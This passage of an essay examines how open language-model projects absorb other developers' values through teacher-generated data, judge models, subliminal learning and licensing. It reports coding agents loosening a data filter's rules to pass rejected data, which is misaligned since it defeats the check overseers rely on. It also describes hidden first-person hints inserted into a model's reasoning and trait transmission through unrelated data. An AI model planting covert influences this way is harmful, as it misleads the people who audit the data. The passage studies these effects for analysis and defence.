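| Only the wording changed | $0 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| A blanket preference for staying ($a$ rises to 3) | $30,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 |
| More weight on family duty ($w_f$ doubles) | $0 | $20,000 | $80,000 |

A model with a blanket preference would tell people to give up $30,000 for a father who is healthy. It would still pass a test that used only hard cases.

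With 200 dilemmas, the standard error of each result is at most about 3.5 percentage points, so a shift of ten points between two versions of the model is unlikely to be chance. The community should repeat the test after every later stage of training, and once more after telling the model to drop any role-play. It should also train a copy of the model on an unrelated constitution, to see how much of the shift would have happened anyway.

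Training a model on a set of values can have side effects, which need separate tests. A model that learns to value family duty may also pick up the idea that daughters owe more of it than sons. The community can check for this by giving the model every dilemma twice, once from a son and once from a daughter, and comparing its decisions.

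## Whose values arrive with borrowed training data and judges?

A community can write its own constitution and still train a model that reflects another developer's opinions, because other developers' models usually generated most of the example answers in its recipe and picked the better answer in most of the preference pairs. This is true even of projects that train their own base models.

### What each project borrowed

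| Project | Base model | Models that wrote answers or reasoning | Models that judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Ai2's own | QwQ-32B and other open reasoning models; two Qwen 3 models for preference pairs | Qwen 3 32B, for chat rewards |
| K2-Horizon | IFM's own | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 for most of the SFT data; Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6 for other data | GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-27B, for selecting source material |
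| Apertus 1.5 | The Swiss project's own | Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and MiniMax M2.7 for reasoning; GPT-OSS-120B-Safeguard for safety; 24 models for the larger model's preference pairs | Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.6-27B |
| Hermes 4 and 4.3 | Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, ByteDance's Seed 36B | DeepSeek R1, Nous's own DeepHermes and others | Separate judge models in DataForge |

Xu and colleagues replaced NVIDIA's safety answers for Apertus with new ones written by OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B-Safeguard and checked by Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The Swiss model therefore learned much of what to refuse from examples written by an American company's model and checked by a Chinese company's model.

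IFM took more of its data ready-made. For K2-Horizon, Liu and colleagues prepared 30 public datasets with 16.6 million examples, and 18 of the 30 carry NVIDIA's Nemotron name. The data includes about 175,000 safety examples. Every example had to pass an automatic check, but only of structure and format, so an example could pass regardless of which requests NVIDIA had decided a model should refuse.

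Liu and colleagues report that many of the teacher models they used to generate data call themselves Claude or ChatGPT in their reasoning. The models may have picked this up from chatbot conversations on the web, or their developers may have trained them on Claude's and ChatGPT's outputs. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash also often mention a "desired oververbosity" level that nobody had asked for. In one snapshot of IFM's synthetic data, 9.2% of the examples contained such a mention. Two rival companies' models are unlikely to have developed such an odd phrase independently. IFM could filter out the phrase, but it had no way to search for less conspicuous patterns from the same source.

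Even when a dataset is fully published, readers can be unable to tell who wrote each part. For some tasks, IFM gave a second model, the advisor, access to the reference solution and the hidden tests. When the first model was about to submit a flawed solution, the advisor wrote a hint in the first person, and the software could insert it at the start of the first model's next block of reasoning. This raised the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt from 54.1% to 73.0%. In the saved example, the hint looks like the first model's own thought. A hint about an untested function is harmless, but a developer could use the same method to insert a political consideration into a model's reasoning about immigration, and a reader of the data would have trouble noticing.

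### What students copy from visible text

The simplest way to pass on a value is through the answers in the training data, as when Bhatia and colleagues' models picked up GPT-3.5's neutral answers on immigration.

DeepSeek R1 is a useful test case because it censors some political subjects and DeepSeek trained six Qwen and Llama models to imitate it. *R1dacted* (2025) tested all six on 10,030 prompts about censored subjects and found that they censored a very small proportion. This is probably because few of DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples dealt with these subjects. Some copying clearly took place, though, since in one case a model introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 and referred the user to the company's official documentation.

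*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found a clearer pattern in a model it calls DeepSeek-R1-70B, presumably the Llama student, the only one of the six with 70 billion parameters. On subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, the model sometimes stopped reasoning as soon as it began, then apologized that it couldn't answer. The researchers call this thought suppression. Skipping the reasoning doesn't seem to cause the refusals, since the model refused only three of 100 queries when the researchers forced it to skip that step. Some of the answers it gave without reasoning were long and followed the party's official positions. Meta's Llama is an unlikely source for those positions, and a test that counts only refusals would miss such answers.

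Another experiment looked at how a refusal begins. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) took opening sentences from the reasoning of the 8-billion-parameter Llama student and had the model continue from each one 15 times. Openings with nearly the same meaning led to consistently different outcomes, and the same openings had broadly similar effects on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. The researchers suggest both students may have inherited these associations from R1. However, the comparison covers a single prompt and lacks a useful control, a student of a different teacher, to test whether any reasoning model would react to these openings in the same way.

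The base model still matters. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared the six students with the models they started from. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student was generally the best at refusing risky requests, ahead of the larger Llama student, although both had learned from R1.

IFM compared K2-Horizon with the two models that wrote most of its SFT data. It asked each model 200 leading questions about institutions and people in the United Arab Emirates and scored the answers for neutrality. K2-Horizon scored 0.818, Kimi K3 0.641 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.660. K2-Horizon had evidently not just copied the other models' political answers, perhaps because the data they wrote mostly demonstrated how to carry out tasks. But a model trained free of DeepSeek's opinions still has the opinions of whoever trained it, and here a state-backed institute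 tested how its own model discusses its own state and decided what counted as neutral.

When acting as an agent, K2-Horizon was more like one of its teachers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. K2-Horizon fully refused 46.9% of 254 harmful tasks, compared with 49.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (a difference of seven tasks) and 57.5% for Kimi K3. K2-Horizon may have learned this from DeepSeek's examples, or the similarity may be a coincidence. Outsiders could find out by running the same tasks on the published checkpoint from just before SFT.

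A group should also check its teachers in every language it uses them for, because a teacher that answers freely in English can still teach a student to refuse in another language. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures and found that Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral refused most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. Some of these refusals occurred only because the model didn't recognize the person.

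### A judge's preferences

A judge can influence a model without writing any of its training text. Qwen3-235B scored answers from 24 models for the larger Apertus model. Twelve of the 24 were Qwen models, which together supplied about 76% of the winning answers. Six Mistral models supplied about 20%.

Part of Qwen's success comes from having some of the strongest models in the pool. But the judge was also one of the 24 models, and it picked its own answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those of Qwen3.5-397B, even though it gave Qwen3.5-397B a slightly higher average score (4.69, against 4.65 for itself). Xu and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out self-preference. They could test for it by having another company's model score the same answers.

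Even a slight preference in the judge could decide many of these comparisons. The winning answer scored at least 4.9 out of five in 86.5% of cases, so the best few answers to a prompt were probably often almost tied. Suppose two answers about immigration are equally good, and the judge gives 4.95 to the one that favors tighter borders and 4.93 to the other. The first becomes the preferred answer, and DPO doesn't take the size of the difference into account. If the judge does this consistently, Apertus learns the same preference from thousands of pairs.

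The losing answers also influenced the Swiss model. EuroLLM-1.7B, a small European model, supplied 37.5% of them, so training moved the Swiss model toward Qwen's way of answering and away from EuroLLM's. The difference was presumably mostly in quality, since EuroLLM had the lowest average score of all 24 models, but training may also have shifted the Swiss model's style and opinions.

### Traits in unrelated data

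A teacher model can also pass on a trait through text unrelated to it, an effect that Cloud and others demonstrated in 2025 and called subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the setup, they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student model trained only on the numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too, and could answer a question about its favorite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

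Cloud and others found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Schrodi and others later found it in a small Gemma model.

The effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose both start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the number prompts change as its weights change. One small training step toward the teacher's outputs, measured by squared error, changes the student's weights by

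$$\delta=\eta J^{\top}J\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\ \ge\ 0$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The second expression is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher in weight space, and it usually moves closer, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts with different weights, this guarantee disappears. The calculation covers a teacher that acquired its trait through training, so it doesn't strictly apply to one that had only been told to love cats.

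Given this condition, the effect is unlikely to be a problem for Olmo, K2-Horizon and Apertus, whose makers trained their own base models and took data from models with other bases. The risk is higher for a group that starts from a Qwen base model and trains it on answers from Alibaba's finished version of the same model. Even if the group removed every political answer from the data, its model could still pick up some of the finished model's leanings.

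*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* adds a second condition in its title by attributing the effect to LoRA. If that is right, groups using Tinker, which offers only LoRA, should be more careful than groups that train all of a model's weights. Dhoot and colleagues' constitutional distillation meets both conditions, since the teacher and student are the same model and the training uses LoRA. The group wants the student to pick up the teacher's trait, but the student might also pick up other traits that the constitution brings out in the teacher.

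### What the licenses allow

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using their services' outputs to develop competing models. These terms bind the customers who accepted them, but it is less clear whether they also bind someone who later downloads a published dataset of those outputs. The restriction presumably helps explain why open projects rely on open-weight teachers, many of them Chinese, so contract terms can affect whose values a model learns.

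Open weights can come with conditions as well. IFM released K2-Horizon under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, but Moonshot AI's license for Kimi K3 may still set terms for people who train on K3's outputs. A group that wants to copy IFM's method should read both licenses.

### Reducing the influence

Filtering is the simplest remedy, but it removes only what somebody thought to look for. IFM searches for other models' names and fragments of their chat formats, which are much easier to recognize than a slight bias on immigration. IFM also had to protect the filter from its own coding agents. When the filter rejected most of a dataset, the easiest fix for an agent was to loosen the rules, so the code now includes an instruction that agents must not change them unless a person types a secret word.

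Rewriting the data can bring in new influences. Xu and colleagues kept 286,000 non-English conversations from a multilingual dataset, but found that some of the dataset's answers contained the name of EuroLLM, a European model. They generated new responses using models chosen at random from three, made by OpenAI, MiniMax and Alibaba. This removed the wrong name but also replaced the European model's answers with those of American and Chinese models.

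Using several teachers, as they did there, helps only with the teachers' individual quirks. If teacher $i$ has a lean of $c+d_i$, where $c$ is common to all the teachers and $d_i$ is its own, the average over $n$ teachers is

$$c+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i$$

With 24 teachers whose individual leans are independent, the second part shrinks to about a fifth of its usual size, but $c$ doesn't shrink at all. Models that learned from the same web pages, or from one another, may have a large $c$. A single judge can also undo the variety, as in the Apertus preference data, where the team generated 6.2 million answers and most of the winners came from one model family. Judges from different companies would help, but all those answers would have to be scored again.

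Letting Apertus criticize its own answers lowered its mathematics performance by about 3%. Its criticism may still reflect Qwen's influence, because the model had already been through preference training with a Qwen judge.

Training without a teacher lowers performance. The runs that went straight to reinforcement learning ended about 30 points behind Olmo 3.1 Think on the 2024 AIME, and even DR Tulu 2 began from an Alibaba model. A group could instead train its model to imitate a teacher first and hope that reinforcement learning weakens the teacher's influence, but an Apertus experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would. Xu and colleagues trained one model to imitate text-only reasoning and another to imitate reasoning about images as well, then gave both the same reinforcement learning. The second model kept its lead in mathematics and reasoning. That result concerns skills, though,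 and opinions learned from a teacher might fade more easily.

Human-written data gives a community the most control over whose values the model learns, but few people will write out thousands of long chains of thought. The Swiss team reduced the writing needed for Romansh by starting with existing text. They used software to translate it into German, then trained the model to translate the German back, with 5,000 examples for each of the language's six varieties. The model therefore learned to produce the original Romansh, and only the prompts were machine-generated.

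A community could do something similar for advice on family duty. It could collect letters or newspaper columns its members already respect and have a model write a question that each one answers. Members could then save their time for correcting drafts on subjects the collection doesn't cover. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 drafts would take 250 hours, or five hours each for 50 volunteers. The community would still have to decide which pieces to include and which volunteers to ask.
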